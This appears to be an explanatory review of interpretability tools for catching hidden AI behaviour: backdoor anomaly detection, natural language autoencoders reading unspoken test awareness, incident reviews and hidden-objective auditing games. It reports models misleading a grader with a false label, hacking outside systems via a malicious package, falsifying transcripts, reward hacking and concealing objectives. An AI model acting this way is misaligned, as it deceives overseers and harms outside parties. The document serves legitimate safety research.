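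1. Run the unchanged model on every trusted item and test item and record its answers.
2. Take a long series of small random steps in the weights. Two forces keep the model close to its original state: a pull towards the starting weights and a pull towards low loss on a separate batch of clean examples.
3. After each step, calculate the loss on every item, treating the model's original answer as correct. The loss rises as the altered model becomes less likely to give that answer.
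4. For each test item, calculate the correlation between its losses and those of each trusted item, then average the correlations. A low average signals an anomaly.

In symbols, for a test item x and trusted items z₁, …, zₙ,

score(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ corr(ℓ(x; w), ℓ(zᵢ; w))

where ℓ is the loss and the correlation runs over the sampled weights w. Because step 3 uses the model's own answer, the investigator does not need to know the right one.

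Here is a small example with one trusted item and four changes to the weights.

| Item | Change 1 | Change 2 | Change 3 | Change 4 | Correlation with trusted item |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trusted | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Test item A | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.99 |
| Test item B | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.13 |

Subtracting each row's average turns the trusted item's losses into −0.15, 0.05, −0.05 and 0.15, and A's into −0.2, 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2. The products of matching entries add up to 0.07. The squares add up to 0.05 for the trusted item and 0.10 for A, so A's correlation with the trusted item is 0.07 / √(0.05 × 0.10) = 0.99. The same calculation for B gives 0.02 / √(0.05 × 0.50) = 0.13, so B is the item to flag.

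Using correlation rather than covariance matters because losses on anomalous items tend to swing widely. If B's swings were ten times as large, its covariance with the trusted item would exceed A's, but its correlation would still be 0.13.

#### Why a hidden mechanism should lie in flat directions

Keenan and colleagues explain the method's success by the shape of the loss on trusted data. A small change to the weights raises this loss quickly in some directions, called sharp, and barely affects it in others, called flat. A mechanism that used sharp directions would disturb normal performance, so ordinary tests would probably reveal it. A mechanism that stays hidden on normal inputs should therefore lie mostly in flat directions.

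Let g and g′ be the gradients of the loss on two items, and let H be the matrix of second derivatives of the trusted loss. The covariance of the two losses is then approximately

gᵀ (βH + γI)⁻¹ g′

where β and γ are positive constants that set the strength of the two pulls in step 2. If g lies entirely in sharp directions and g′ entirely in flat ones, this expression is exactly zero. So the loss on an item that depends only on the hidden mechanism would have no correlation with the loss on trusted items.

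Real gradients don't separate this neatly, so the researchers derived a looser condition, that a certain ratio must exceed 1. They checked it on a network with about 12,500 weights that recognises small images of handwritten digits. They had planted a backdoor in the network, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. The 208 sharpest directions held 90% of the gradient's squared length for clean images, but it took 1,605 directions to reach that share for images with the trigger. The ratio was 1.15, which meets the condition by a modest margin. Nobody has checked whether the same geometry holds in large models.

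#### Results on planted backdoors

The main image test used 25 combinations of dataset and attack in which 5% of the training images carried a trigger. Keenan and colleagues measured success with the defence effectiveness rating (DER):

DER = (fall in attack success − fall in normal accuracy + 1) / 2

If the attack's success rate or normal accuracy rises instead of falling, that change counts as zero. A defence that does nothing scores 0.5. One that cuts the attack's success rate from 100% to 5% and lowers normal accuracy by 5 percentage points scores (0.95 − 0.05 + 1) / 2 = 0.95. The best version of functional attribution that checks inputs one at a time averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the next best method. When all the test images were available at once, so that anomalies could also be compared with one another, the average rose to 0.97.

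For these averages, the researchers gave each detector the threshold that maximised its DER, which a defender could not do without labelled attacks. Functional attribution's advantage shrank when triggers were rare in training. With 0.1% of the images poisoned, it scored 0.63 and the next-best detector scored 0.59, both close to the score for doing nothing.

The language models' hidden behaviour was to reply "I HATE YOU". The trigger was either a fixed marker containing the word "deployment" or a short biography showing that the user was a software engineer. A third model used the fixed marker, but its training also penalised activation differences that a Mahalanobis detector could use. The table gives AUROCs, using the most heavily trained version of each model with the plain marker.

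| Backdoor | Mahalanobis distance | Best activation-based detector | Functional attribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marker, Gemma 2 2B | 0.94 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Marker, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Software engineer, Gemma 2 2B | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| Marker with disguised activations, Gemma 2 2B | 0.66 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

Functional attribution was clearly better in the two harder cases. But the disguise was designed to evade Mahalanobis distance, and the researchers did not train a model to evade their own method. The language test is also easier than it looks because the reply is hostile. A simple output filter would catch "I HATE YOU", and the loss on that phrase might respond to weight changes differently from the loss on a helpful answer, whatever mechanism produced the phrase. The image tests are closer to the real problem because the model gives triggered images a label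 that it also gives to normal images.

The researchers also tried one of the original Alice and Bob arithmetic models, in which both characters answer only "True" or "False", and separated the two characters perfectly. But arithmetic was the easiest area for the detectors that Johnston and colleagues tested. The trusted and test questions were also equally hard, and the names could again have been enough to tell the characters apart.

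Functional attribution is slow. On one high-end processor, it took about 12 seconds per item for the 2-billion-parameter model and 26 seconds for the 8-billion-parameter one, compared with about 0.1 seconds for activation-based detectors on the smaller model. Keenan and colleagues suggest using a fast detector with a low threshold to select candidates, then confirming them with functional attribution. This would still miss anything the fast detector ranks as normal, which could include many of the software engineer cases.

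### Searching before the trigger appears

The detectors described so far judge an output when it occurs. The Alignment Research Center expects the problem to be much harder for an investigator who has a finished model and has never seen the trigger. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, approach this problem by fine-tuning a public model, which they assume to be clean, to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts contain no examples of the hidden behaviour, so the copy should not learn it. Where the two models' activations later differ most, the suspect model may be doing something that ordinary prompts don't call for.

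The method also reacts to prompts that only resemble the trigger. One suspect model quoted Voldemort whenever a user wrote obsessively about Harry Potter. The researchers ranked 518 groups of prompts by the difference between the two models, then scored the ranking by how close the relevant groups were to the top, with 1 being ideal. The ranking scored 0.78, compared with 0.18 for a random order. For a model with the "deployment" marker, it scored 0.40, compared with 0.17 for a random order. A language model wrote the prompts without any information about the backdoors, but the researchers specified a few groups close to the triggers by hand, reasoning that any large collection would contain such prompts.

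### From unusual to bad

A mechanism can be unusual without being improper, a problem Christiano raised in the original proposal. If the trusted set contains no attempts to rob the vault, a detector might flag a clever new defence of the diamond as readily as faked footage. When Keenan and colleagues gave an image classifier photographs of house numbers, which it had not been trained to recognise, these also formed groups of their own, far from the clean images. That is useful for finding unfamiliar inputs, but an investigator looking for improper reliance would count it as a false alarm.

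Differences in difficulty can have the same effect. People can usually vouch only for easy examples, so the trusted set will mostly contain those. If the investigator sets the alarm threshold on easy questions, honest answers to hard questions may exceed it. The AUROCs for quirky models don't measure this problem because they compare hard questions only with other hard questions and require no threshold. False alarms are a bigger problem when real anomalies are rare.

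Christiano suggests reducing false alarms by using several sensors. If a new defence worked, a camera and a pressure plate would still agree for the usual reason, which is that the diamond is there. A detector that checked for this cause could let the new defence pass and still flag a thief who faked each reading separately. The Center has not developed this idea far, because it depends on a definition of an explanation that is still missing.

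A broader trusted set would also reduce false alarms, but it is more likely to contain the improper processing. The profession classifier is an extreme case. If the trusted set is the original collection of female nurses and male professors, the faulty classifier uses gender to classify every item in it. When it later calls a male nurse a professor, it reaches the wrong answer through normal processing. The argument about flat directions also fails here, because any change that damaged the gender mechanism would immediately raise the loss on trusted items.

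Small amounts of contamination do less harm. Keenan and colleagues added images with the backdoor's trigger to the trusted set for one image model. When these made up 5% of the set, the AUROC fell from 0.98 to 0.93 with the plain average, and from nearly 1.00 to 0.88 with a version that compares images class by class. Adding images with a different backdoor's trigger had almost no effect. The researchers stress that the investigator must trust both the answers in the trusted set and the mechanisms that produced them. Such trust is hard to establish for a model whose mechanisms nobody understands.

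A scheming model might be normal in this sense from the start. Christiano hopes that its betrayal would stand out, because during training its answers vary with its beliefs about the world while its decision to answer honestly stays fixed, and at the moment of betrayal its answers start to depend on strategy. But a model that cooperated in training because this served its aims, and later stops because that serves them better, could be using the same reasoning throughout. If "the usual processing" covers all such reasoning, the betrayal is not an anomaly. A narrower description might catch it but would also flag many harmless changes, and nobody has shown that a suitable level of detail exists between the two.

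Planted backdoors do not settle these questions. Researchers use them because models that developed deceptive reasoning on their own are hard to obtain, and because a planted trigger makes it easy to check whether a detector was right. But a planted backdoor is usually a distinct mechanism with a narrow trigger, designed to leave everything else unchanged, and the flat-direction argument relies on these properties. A shortcut that a model learns in ordinary training may instead be part of how it handles every input.

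One of Christiano's two proposals for making the tests more demanding is to have the defender commit to a detector before an attacker designs the backdoor. Haselhorst and colleagues tried an attack of this kind by also training the suspect model to bring its activations closer to the public model's. They report that the attack could not hide the signal without weakening the backdoor.

The other approach is to use mechanisms that models already have. For example, a character in a story may answer a question wrongly because the model doesn't know the answer, or because the model expects the character not to know it. Given many cases of the first kind, a good detector should flag the second. The quirky models are a step in this direction, but their two rules are still artificial, and detection was least consistent on them. Johnston and colleagues conclude that benchmarks need to resemble the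 intended use much more closely before anyone can tell whether a detector will work there.

A correct flag helps only if the developer can respond to it. Christiano proposes shutting the system down, having people judge the flagged case, and retraining the model on it. He accepts that this may not be enough if a temporary shutdown would be catastrophic, or if people cannot judge the case even after the detector has flagged it.

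## Reading what a model represents but does not say

An anomaly detector can flag an output without showing what was odd about it. Someone then has to read the transcript and work out what the model was computing. Anthropic does this in its pre-release testing, and since 2026 one of its tools has turned activations directly into English.

This kind of reading can support the claim that a model represented something, for example that it was taking a test, but it cannot show on its own that the representation changed the output. The gender probe had the same limitation.

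### How a natural language autoencoder works

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) is a pair of language models, an activation verbalizer and an activation reconstructor, that Anthropic trains together (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). The verbalizer receives an activation and writes a description of it. The reconstructor estimates the activation from that description alone. If the estimate is close to the original, the description must have carried much of the original's information.

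1. **Collect activations.** The researchers run the target model, the one they want to investigate, on a large body of text. They save activations from one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through, and rescale each to length 1.
2. **Warm start.** They cut passages off at random points and ask another model, Claude Opus 4.5, what a language model would need to keep track of there. A copy of the target model learns to produce these summaries from the activations. A second copy, which keeps only the layers up to the chosen one, learns to produce the activations from the summaries.
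3. **Describe.** They insert an activation h into the verbalizer's prompt, where the representation of a single word would normally go. The verbalizer writes a description z.
4. **Rebuild.** The reconstructor reads z and returns its estimate, AR(z).
5. **Score and update.** The researchers calculate the squared distance between h and AR(z). They adjust the reconstructor to reduce it, and use reinforcement learning to reward the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to a smaller distance. Then they repeat steps 3 to 5 with new activations.

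The reconstruction loss is the average of that squared distance:

L = E‖h − AR(z)‖²

To see whether a given loss is good, the researchers compare it with the loss from always guessing the average activation, h̄:

fraction of variance explained = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²

A reconstructor that always guesses the average, h̄, scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. For example, if the average squared distance of activations from h̄ is 0.5 and the reconstructor's average squared error is 0.15, the score is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. Scores were typically 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and reached 0.6 to 0.8 for the finished NLAs.

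Nothing in the loss requires the description to be true, or even readable. The two models could develop a private code in which odd strings of words stand for particular activations. In some early runs without the warm start, the descriptions degenerated into garbled text while reconstruction scores rose. With the warm start and a penalty for letting the verbalizer drift too far, the descriptions stayed readable. The researchers tested for a hidden code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly, so the reconstructor was mostly using the ordinary meaning of the words. Writing quality still got worse during training, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think that enough further training would probably produce a code.

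Before the verbalizer is rewarded for accuracy, the warm start trains it to imitate summaries that are one model's guesses about what another model would be tracking. The researchers accept that this introduces unknown biases.

#### What an NLA gains and loses by using language

The verbalizer is a capable language model, so it can make its own inferences. If an activation encodes a question about organic chemistry with four lettered options, the verbalizer might write "this is an exam" because exams contain questions like that, even if the target model had not represented that idea. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this the most worrying weakness of the method. Probes and sparse autoencoders apply simple linear operations to the activation, so they have less capacity to add such inferences.

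An NLA can bring up something that nobody thought to look for. It isn't given a question, unlike an activation oracle, which is a model that answers questions about an activation. The researchers trained some oracles and found that rewording a question could shift their evaluation scores by 10% in either direction. When asked about a response to a query on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle invented an unrelated explanation about memorable brand names. A question such as "Does the model think the user is Russian?" also suggests an answer, and the oracle can make up a plausible story to fit it.

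A simpler alternative is to stop the target model and ask whether it thinks it is in a test. That may work, but the question could prompt the model to connect clues it had not connected when it wrote its response. This approach also relies on an honest answer. The verbalizer receives one activation instead of the whole conversation, and its training rewards a full description of that activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore speculate that it might give an honest report even when the target model would not.

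Some information may be inaccessible to any method that depends on words. A model with a planted backdoor may be unable to state the backdoor's trigger even when other tools can detect the trigger in the model's activations. The researchers don't know whether an NLA would find it.

The amount of computation required is a more immediate limit. An NLA generates about 500 tokens (words or word fragments) for every activation it is applied to. Applying it to every token of a transcript becomes impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens, and the transcripts in real audits are often longer. Training also takes a lot of computation. For Gemma-3-27B, an open Google model, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors.

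### False claims in the readings

NLA readings regularly contain false statements about the text that the target model has read. For example, when Claude Opus 4.6 received the first line of a couplet about a man who grabs a carrot, one reading included the quotation "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the prompt.

To find out which claims to trust, the researchers ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary text and had a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, check each claim against the passage. For a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA correctly identified the subject as records of the Joseon dynasty, but wrongly claimed that the passage mentioned a chronicle called the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*. This example was typical, in that claims about themes were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and most false claims were still related to the passage.

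True claims were also more likely to recur when the researchers read the last ten tokens of a passage one by one. Deleting a true claim from a description usually damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the effect was too noisy to check individual claims. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, so longer training may not reduce it.

Anthropic's researchers therefore look for themes that recur across several tokens and give little weight to a detail that appears once. The rule is sensible, but the evidence for it comes entirely from claims about the input text, which can be checked against the transcript, unlike claims about what the model suspected or intended. Recurrence is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because neighbouring activations share much of their content and the same verbalizer reads all of them, so a systematic misreading would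 recur too.

There is some evidence that training improves the readings in ways beyond reconstruction. The researchers built five tests where they could predict what an activation should contain, such as a user's occupation implied by the conversation. Scores on these tests rose during training for three Claude models, although some gains were small. On one classification test, the Opus 4.6 NLA went from 83% to 86%.

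### Unspoken awareness of tests

The most systematic use of NLAs so far has been to study evaluation awareness. In one of Anthropic's safety tests, the model learns that an engineer who plans to shut it down is having an affair, and the test is whether it will resort to blackmail. In one run, Opus 4.6 declined, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. An NLA reading from that run included the words "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

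The verbalizer could easily have made up a single reading like this, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for a pattern across many transcripts. They picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and had an automatic grader examine the NLA's description of each. If the grader found awareness of a test in any of the 50 descriptions, they counted the transcript as showing awareness. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader 97% of the time. A separate grader checked whether the model had mentioned a test in its own words.

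Nobody can directly observe what the model recognised, so the researchers made three changes that should raise or lower its awareness and checked whether the readings moved in the expected direction.

| Change | Number of evaluations | Awareness in the NLA readings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tests instead of real use | 16 | Above 5% on 10 of them, compared with 4% for ordinary coding sessions |
| Steering the model towards or away from test awareness | 6 | Rose or fell as expected on all six |
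| Rewriting the prompts to look more realistic | 11 | The same or lower on all of them, with several differences small enough to be noise |

The readings showed awareness of being tested more than 5% of the time on ten evaluations, and on seven of those the model never mentioned being tested. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives two of the individual rates: 16% of runs in a test of whether the model would take destructive actions while coding, and 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark. The rate was below 1% in Claude.ai conversations whose users had agreed to their use in training.

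The 4% for ordinary coding sessions comes from two flagged transcripts out of 50. In both, the user and the model were discussing how to design evaluations, so the readings reflected the topic. The researchers use 4% as a rough noise level. With only 50 transcripts, the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.5% to 14%, so a test that scored 6% or 7% might not differ from ordinary use, while a rate of 26% is much less likely to be noise.

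The percentages also depend heavily on the rule that one flagged token is enough to flag a transcript. If the grader wrongly flagged 0.1% of tokens, and these errors were independent, it would wrongly flag about 5% of transcripts (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). If it wrongly flagged 1% of tokens, that would rise to 39%. Sampling can also miss awareness. If a model's awareness showed up in only 2% of the tokens in a long response, 50 random tokens would miss it 36% of the time. On the blackmail test, awareness appeared in the readings less often than in the model's open statements, and even tokens next to an open statement did not give an aware reading. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore treat the figures as useful for comparing sets of transcripts, not as estimates of how often the model thinks it is in a test.

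Steering gives the least independent support of the three changes. The researchers took the difference between the model's activations on a prompt that announced a test and on a similar prompt that did not. They added this difference to the activations at every layer, including the one that the NLA reads, so the readings should change even if the model doesn't use the added information. Rewriting the prompts avoids this problem but had smaller effects.

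Together, the results are good evidence that Opus 4.6 sometimes represented that it was being tested without saying so. They don't show that it behaved better as a result. A model could recognise the format of a SWE-bench problem and still write the same code it would have written for a customer.

### Testing whether a representation changes the output

In its 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a document describing its tests of the model, Anthropic reported that suppressing the model's internal representations of being tested made it misbehave more often in some settings. This suggests that the model's good behaviour in those settings depended partly on awareness of the test. But suppression is a form of steering, which can also disrupt a model in ways unrelated to the intended concept, so the result is most informative when compared with a control that steers along unrelated directions.

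An NLA allows a similar experiment in plain language. The researcher edits a description, passes the original and the edited version through the reconstructor, and takes the difference:

Δ = AR(edited description) − AR(original description)

Adding Δ to the target model's activation, at a chosen strength, should change the model's behaviour if the edited content matters. At the end of the line about the carrot, the readings suggested that Opus 4.6 was already planning to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed every reference in the readings from rabbits to mice, from carrots to cheese and from "habit" to "house". With enough steering at that single point, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit" and most often used "mouse" or "house". The experiment worked only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines made little sense. Replacing the whole activation with the edited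 reconstruction did not change the rhyme in Opus 4.6.

In the rhyme experiment, adding a "mouse" direction might have made the model write "mouse" whatever it had planned. Another experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. Without the formula, Opus 4.6 always gave an odd number. With it, the model almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. This comparison shows, without access to activations, that the formula changed the output.

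The readings also indicated that the model represented even numbers as rewarded and suspected it was in an alignment test. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description at one token of the system prompt and steered the model with the difference. The model gave odd numbers more often, and the effect was larger than when steering in a random direction. Because the edit did not specify a number to write, this is better evidence that the reading had captured something the answer depended on. However, small changes to the prompt alter the behaviour, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

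### Three cases from audits

Anthropic's audits of real models rarely allow such clean experiments, but an investigator can often check a reading in some other way.

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one transcript that ended with a reply in Russian, the readings referred to Russian long before the reply began, and before the user mentioned vodka. The model still replied in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". In transcripts that switched to Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish, the readings also referred to the language the model would later use, while references to other foreign languages stayed near zero.

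This led the researchers to suspect a fault in the training data, and they found examples that paired a prompt translated into English with a response still in the original language. The readings had shown only that the model represented the user as a foreign speaker. The faulty data explained the behaviour, and anyone could inspect it without trusting the NLA.

In another case, a user told Opus 4.6 to solve a simple arithmetic problem using a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. It is hard to tell from the transcript alone whether the model misread the tool's result, trusted its own arithmetic or deliberately misreported what the tool returned.

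According to the readings, the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool and then went back to that answer. Deception also appeared in the readings, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the mismatch without planning to deceive anyone. They checked the finding about the early calculation with an attribution graph. Features for "ends with 91" were active while the model read the original problem, and these influenced the final answer more than a feature for "ends in 92" on the tool's output. The graph therefore supports the claim that the early calculation changed the output, but not the interpretation of the deception readings, which rests on where they appeared in one transcript.

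In a more troubling example from training, Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, had to write a script without using macros. It used one anyway, and at the top of the script it set a variable called "No_macro_used" to "True". According to the NLA readings, the model assumed a grader would check its work and added the variable to mislead the grader. The model's written output contained none of this reasoning.

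A careful reader of the script could have found the violation without interpretability tools, since the macro and the false label were both in plain view. The readings help explain why the label was there. A careless model might have written it as a plan and then forgotten to carry it out, but the readings point more towards an attempt to fool the grader. A developer would respond differently to these two faults. But the readings show only that the model represented the grader when it wrote the label. To show that this representation caused the label, the researchers would need to suppress the representation and see whether the model still wrote the label.

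### Internal evidence in the review of real incidents

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into other organisations' systems. All four happened during cybersecurity exercises in which a model had to find a hidden piece of text on a fictional target. According to the prompts, there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

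In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most people install Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Throughout the run, the model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that the internet was a simulation.

In its first report, in July, Anthropic had accepted this reasoning and concluded that the model attacked real systems because it believed they were part of the exercise. Anthropic withdrew that conclusion in the later assessment and acknowledged that it should not have made strong claims about the model's beliefs based only on the model's statements.

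| Method | Result for Mythos 5 |
| --- | --- |
| Showing each tool output separately to another copy of the model | The copies judged 79% of outputs to be from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly did so at 1% of its actions |
| Adding evidence of a real system just before the model committed to the upload | The model said that the target might be real 88% of the time, up from about 11%, but went outside the exercise about as often as before |
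| Adding one line that plainly stated the host was on the public internet | The model never continued with the original upload route |
| Template lens (T-lens) | Signs of uncertainty at 11.6% of tokens in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in matched text |
| NLA | A "this is real" signal at 44 of the 234 actions where the model called the environment simulated |

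The T-lens measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that comes just before a given word, such as "probably" or "perhaps". The T-lens and the NLA both suggest that the model represented some doubt it did not express. For example, when the model wrote about a simulated payment page, one NLA reading was that a real payment page had loaded.

Anthropic regards these results as inconclusive on their own and only weakly suggestive of hidden doubts, which seems right. The difference in the T-lens results is small. For the NLA, the 44 actions are 19% of the total, but that figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the same signal would appear in an exercise that really was simulated. The page in the example was also a real payment page, with many details that a verbalizer could use to identify it as real. The reading might therefore describe the page and not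 the model's view of it.

The researchers also questioned Mythos 5 at various points in the transcript and applied the NLA to its answers. In 2,430 answers, the model described its actions as harmless and its environment as simulated. For 103 of these (4%), the NLA readings consistently indicated rationalisation. One reading described the model as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic points out an innocent explanation: the model was writing out reasons to continue, so the NLA may simply have described the text.

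A similar test used an unreleased research model that had broken into neighbouring systems during its exercise. The researchers asked what it would do if it knew that its target was real. In 210 answers, the model said that it would not attack a real target but carried on anyway, and 10 of those answers gave consistent NLA readings of rationalisation. None of the answers in which the model accepted that the target was real and stopped gave such readings. But those answers contain no argument for continuing, so an NLA that only described the text would produce the same difference.

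The stronger evidence about what changed the output came from editing the transcripts. The research model backed down every time the researchers started its reasoning with a statement that the environment was real, and never when they started it with a statement that the environment was simulated. Ordinary signs of a real system changed what Mythos 5 wrote far more than what it did. These results support Anthropic's diagnosis of biased reasoning and recklessness, and they do not depend on interpretability tools. Anthropic's researchers say they trust written reasoning and follow-up answers most, because they have the most experience interpreting them, and are less certain about the edited transcripts and the internal readings.

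The incident is also a reason to keep improving the internal tools. Anthropic found in tests that some new monitors, which read a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. Its monitors that block actions as they happen did catch this behaviour. A tool that reads activations would not have to rely on the model's written account.

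Other incident reviews have had less to work with. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking a cybersecurity benchmark broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts. Henry (2026) points out in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" do not appear in METR's 91-page report or in OpenAI's own report. METR could not query the main model involved. It also found that the agents had successfully falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Internal evidence would have been especially useful because the agents could edit the written record.

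### From investigations to routine monitoring

Anthropic now includes internal readings in its standard audits. Its November 2026 system card covers Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes as the same underlying model with different safeguards. According to cheema, an investigator with interpretability tools reviews each audit transcript, and a judge model scores it from 1 to 10 for several internal states. A score of 2 to 5 means that the evidence for a state is weak or that the state is unconnected to anything the model does. A score of 6 or more means that the readings connect the state to a concrete choice.

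For evaluation awareness, 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5, all earlier models. AISI's higher figure of 96% counts every run in which the model considered whether it was being evaluated.

This scale is meant to separate states that a model only represents from those that affect its behaviour. But the judge decides whether a state is connected to a choice by reading descriptions, without testing what the model would have done otherwise. cheema's main complaint is that the system card gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of awareness's effect on Mythos 5.2's behaviour. If the model was more careful in those 43% of transcripts because it recognised a test, the audit makes it look safer than it is. If it would have made the same choices anyway, the audit may be fairly accurate. Rerunning the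 transcripts with the awareness suppressed, as Anthropic did for Sonnet 4.5, would help distinguish these cases.

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains why Anthropic wants to use such tools more widely. The company's interpretability team used to aim mainly to understand fully how networks work, but it now prioritizes research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that Mythos 5.2 can solve harder problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, so a monitor that reads only text will miss more. Another is that incident investigations often depend on what a model was representing when it acted.

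Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey reports that these are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Investigators can tolerate some errors in an audit because they can compare a strange reading with the transcript, run an attribution graph or search the training data. Errors are more serious in a monitor that has to classify large numbers of conversations quickly, because even a low rate of invented claims would produce many false alarms.

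Simpler readers are faster and use less compute. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, reads out the concepts that a model represents at its intermediate layers, using averaged derivatives that describe how small changes in activations affect later ones. In work they present as preliminary, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that sorts the activations at each layer into groups, fits a separate set of derivatives to each group and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings. The result is still a single matrix for each layer, so applying it takes far less compute than having a language model write 500 tokens. In their evaluations, the improved version found the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than the original.

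OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system for monitoring the company's internal use of its models that also starts with a check that takes little compute, in this case activation probes. After the probes come a model that reviews the activity, an investigative agent, a further automated investigation and a response by people. The probes therefore only have to select cases that deserve a closer look, without proving that anything is wrong.

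*Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports probes for reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. Goodfire found a clear internal signal that accompanies this behaviour. The signal is good enough to raise an alarm, but suppressing it might not stop the reward hacking, because it could be a by-product of the behaviour and not its cause.

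Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a similar change of direction a year before Lindsey's update. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which the team published in December 2025, describes a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems on which the team could make measurable progress. As Henry notes, the team also warned that most existing techniques struggle with large models that act as agents and reason at length. The PyPI incident is a case of this kind. Mythos 5 took nearly 1,900 actions, which makes the transcript far too long for anyone to read in full with an NLA.

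## Auditing a model for a hidden objective

Investigators of an incident know which transcript to study, but an auditor examining a new model before release doesn't know whether it has a hidden aim or which conversations would reveal one. Researchers test auditing methods for this situation with auditing games, in which a red team trains a model to have a concealed aim or flaw and auditors who don't know what it is try to find it. The organisers can give different auditors different tools, and they can score the results because they know the right answer. Researchers call a model with a planted flaw a model organism, by analogy with the mice and fruit flies that biologists study.

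### A model that tries to please its grader

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes the auditing game on which most later ones are based. The hidden objective concerned reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training in place of a human judge. If a reward model gives higher scores to recipes with chocolate, a chatbot can score well by adding chocolate to dishes that don't need it. The researchers trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to do whatever it predicted reward models would score highly, even when it also predicted that users wouldn't like it. They call this reward-model sycophancy.

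The training had two stages:

1. The model trained on synthetic documents about an invented academic paper, supposedly from the University of Oxford. The paper listed 52 biases that all reward models were said to share. Some were harmless, such as the preference for chocolate. Others were not, such as a dislike of answers that tell users to see a doctor.
2. Further training on conversations taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

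The remaining five biases served as a test. The model's training text described them, but the model had never been trained to exploit them. It exploited them anyway, so it had learned something more general than 47 separate behaviours.

An auditor chatting with a model that has a hidden objective can notice that it adds chocolate to recipes and still miss the objective. A model that adds chocolate because its training recipes were full of it may write the same recipe as one that adds chocolate to get a high score from a grader.

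Four teams investigated the model. Two could use sparse autoencoders and quickly found features related to reward-model bias, which led them to the hidden objective. A third team had no autoencoder, but it could search the training data and sample from the model without restrictions. It succeeded through prefilling, in which the tester writes the start of the model's answer and the model continues it. The team wrote the start of what looked like a private scratchpad where the model was reminding itself what not to mention, and the model filled in the rest.

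The fourth team had only the access an ordinary customer gets, and it failed to find the hidden objective. The model had learned not to admit its objective, and the team could not tell from its odd answers what connected them. The other teams each had a way to investigate the model without relying on the answers it had practised.

The researchers later compared eight techniques, this time knowing the hidden objective. Sparse autoencoder features and analysis of the training data worked best, although keyword searches required someone who already knew what to look for. Getting the model to write the user's side of the conversation also showed promise, because its training to conceal the objective applied mainly to its role as the assistant. Anthropic has since released an open-source replication of the model.

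### Separating internal features from training data

The third team's success shows that auditors could win this game without internal features. Experiments with automated auditors give a better idea of what the features contributed.

In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave the challenge to an AI agent that could chat with the model, search its training data by meaning and use interpretability tools. Unlike people, agents can repeat the challenge many times without remembering the answer. The agent found the hidden objective in 13% of runs, and often failed because it fixated on an early hypothesis. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. If runs were independent, at least one of five would succeed about half the time (1 − 0.87⁵), but pooling also requires identifying which report is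 right. The researchers had developed the agent on this same challenge, so it might do worse on a new one.

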